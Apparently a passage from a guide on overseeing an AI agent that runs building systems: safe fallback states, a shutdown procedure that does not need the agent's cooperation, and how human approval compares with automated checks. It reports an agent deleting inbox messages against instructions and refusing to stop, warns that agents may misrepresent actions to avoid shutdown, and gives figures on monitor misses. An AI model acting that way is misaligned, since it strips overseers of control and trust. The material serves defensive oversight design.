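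| Subsystem | Safe state | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | Usual airflow, never below the minimum | Local controllers |
| Heating | Normal schedule | The old timer program |
| Lighting | On in corridors and occupied rooms | Motion sensors and wall switches |
| Doors | Exits open from inside, laboratory locked from outside | Door controllers and badges |
| Power | Freezers on, other circuits unchanged until somebody checks them | Circuit breakers and the crew |
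| Cameras | Normal position, still recording | Camera software |

The limit of four heater starts in five minutes has to apply here too, so 12 heaters take ten minutes to return to their schedule.

Somebody has to maintain the older automation so that it works when it resumes, and the drills should include it. A timer program that nobody has updated for two years may still treat a new bedroom as a storeroom.

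### Disconnecting the agent

The crew need a procedure for stopping the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation. Yan recounts how an agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and didn't stop when she told it to. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. The stop button should therefore act on the gateway and the network instead of sending the agent a message.

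| Step | Sign that it failed |
|---|---|
| 1. Make the gateway refuse all new commands from the agent | The gateway accepts a command after the stop time |
| 2. Cancel the agent's credentials, stop any agents it started, and close other routes such as vendor websites | The firewall shows a connection from the agent's machine, or a door controller logs a new change |
| 3. Delete its waiting requests, unused approvals and scheduled jobs | Equipment changes at an hour when nobody planned a change |
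| 4. Clear its commands, or wait for them to expire | A controller still holds one of the agent's values after 15 minutes |
| 5. Restart the older automation, one subsystem at a time | A setting keeps switching between two values, or nothing controls it |
| 6. Check the results with independent measurements and a walk through the building | The screen shows normal airflow, but a portable meter shows too little |
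| 7. Save the records and tell the crew who controls each subsystem | Two people each think the other is watching the ventilation |

The crew should block new commands from the agent before clearing its existing ones, because otherwise the agent may send them again. If a step fails, they should switch that subsystem to its local manual controls before looking for the cause. A fire or gas alarm takes priority over this procedure, and the fixed safety functions keep working throughout.

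Suppose somebody presses the button at 02:00. The agent's last commands expire by 02:15, and the last heaters restart by 02:25. At 02:30 a crew member compares the measured airflow and temperatures with the values the older automation should produce. If the airflow in one wing is still low, a damper may have stuck or another program may be commanding it.

Any crew member should be able to disconnect the agent, because a mistaken disconnection wastes little more than some electricity. Only a named person who knows why it was disconnected should be able to reconnect it, and the agent should normally return at an earlier stage of access.

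### Are people the weaker safeguard?

Anthropic's experiment supports a serious objection to relying on people. They are slower than software and, at least when they read long series of requests, less reliable. The automated check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Having a person review everything the check allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

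Much of the objection is sound. An automated check is a better first filter than a tired person, and an owner shouldn't treat approval as strong protection. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes a human response to an alarm as low-integrity protection if it reduces risk by a factor of no more than ten. To claim a larger reduction, the owner has to treat the sensor, alarm, operator and equipment together as a safety instrumented system, which must meet stricter standards. Approving an agent's request is a different task, but the experiments suggest that even a factor of ten would overstate the protection it gives. Catching 13.6 percent of dangerous commands reduces the risk by a factor of about 1.2, and the best screen that Hossain and colleagues tested would reduce it by a factor of about four.

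Where speed matters most, as in a fire, fixed logic acts without waiting for a person or the agent. The agent's speed is useful for routine adjustments, which don't need approval. People approve the remaining commands, which have serious consequences and allow enough time to think.

The automated checks also make mistakes. Anthropic reported in an earlier article that its check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Often it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

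A person who reads the same text as the automated check will probably add little. The station's crew can get information that the software doesn't have, for example by opening freezer 2 to see what's inside or asking a colleague whether she still needs the samples. They have time to do this with 13 requests a day, but not with 30 an hour.
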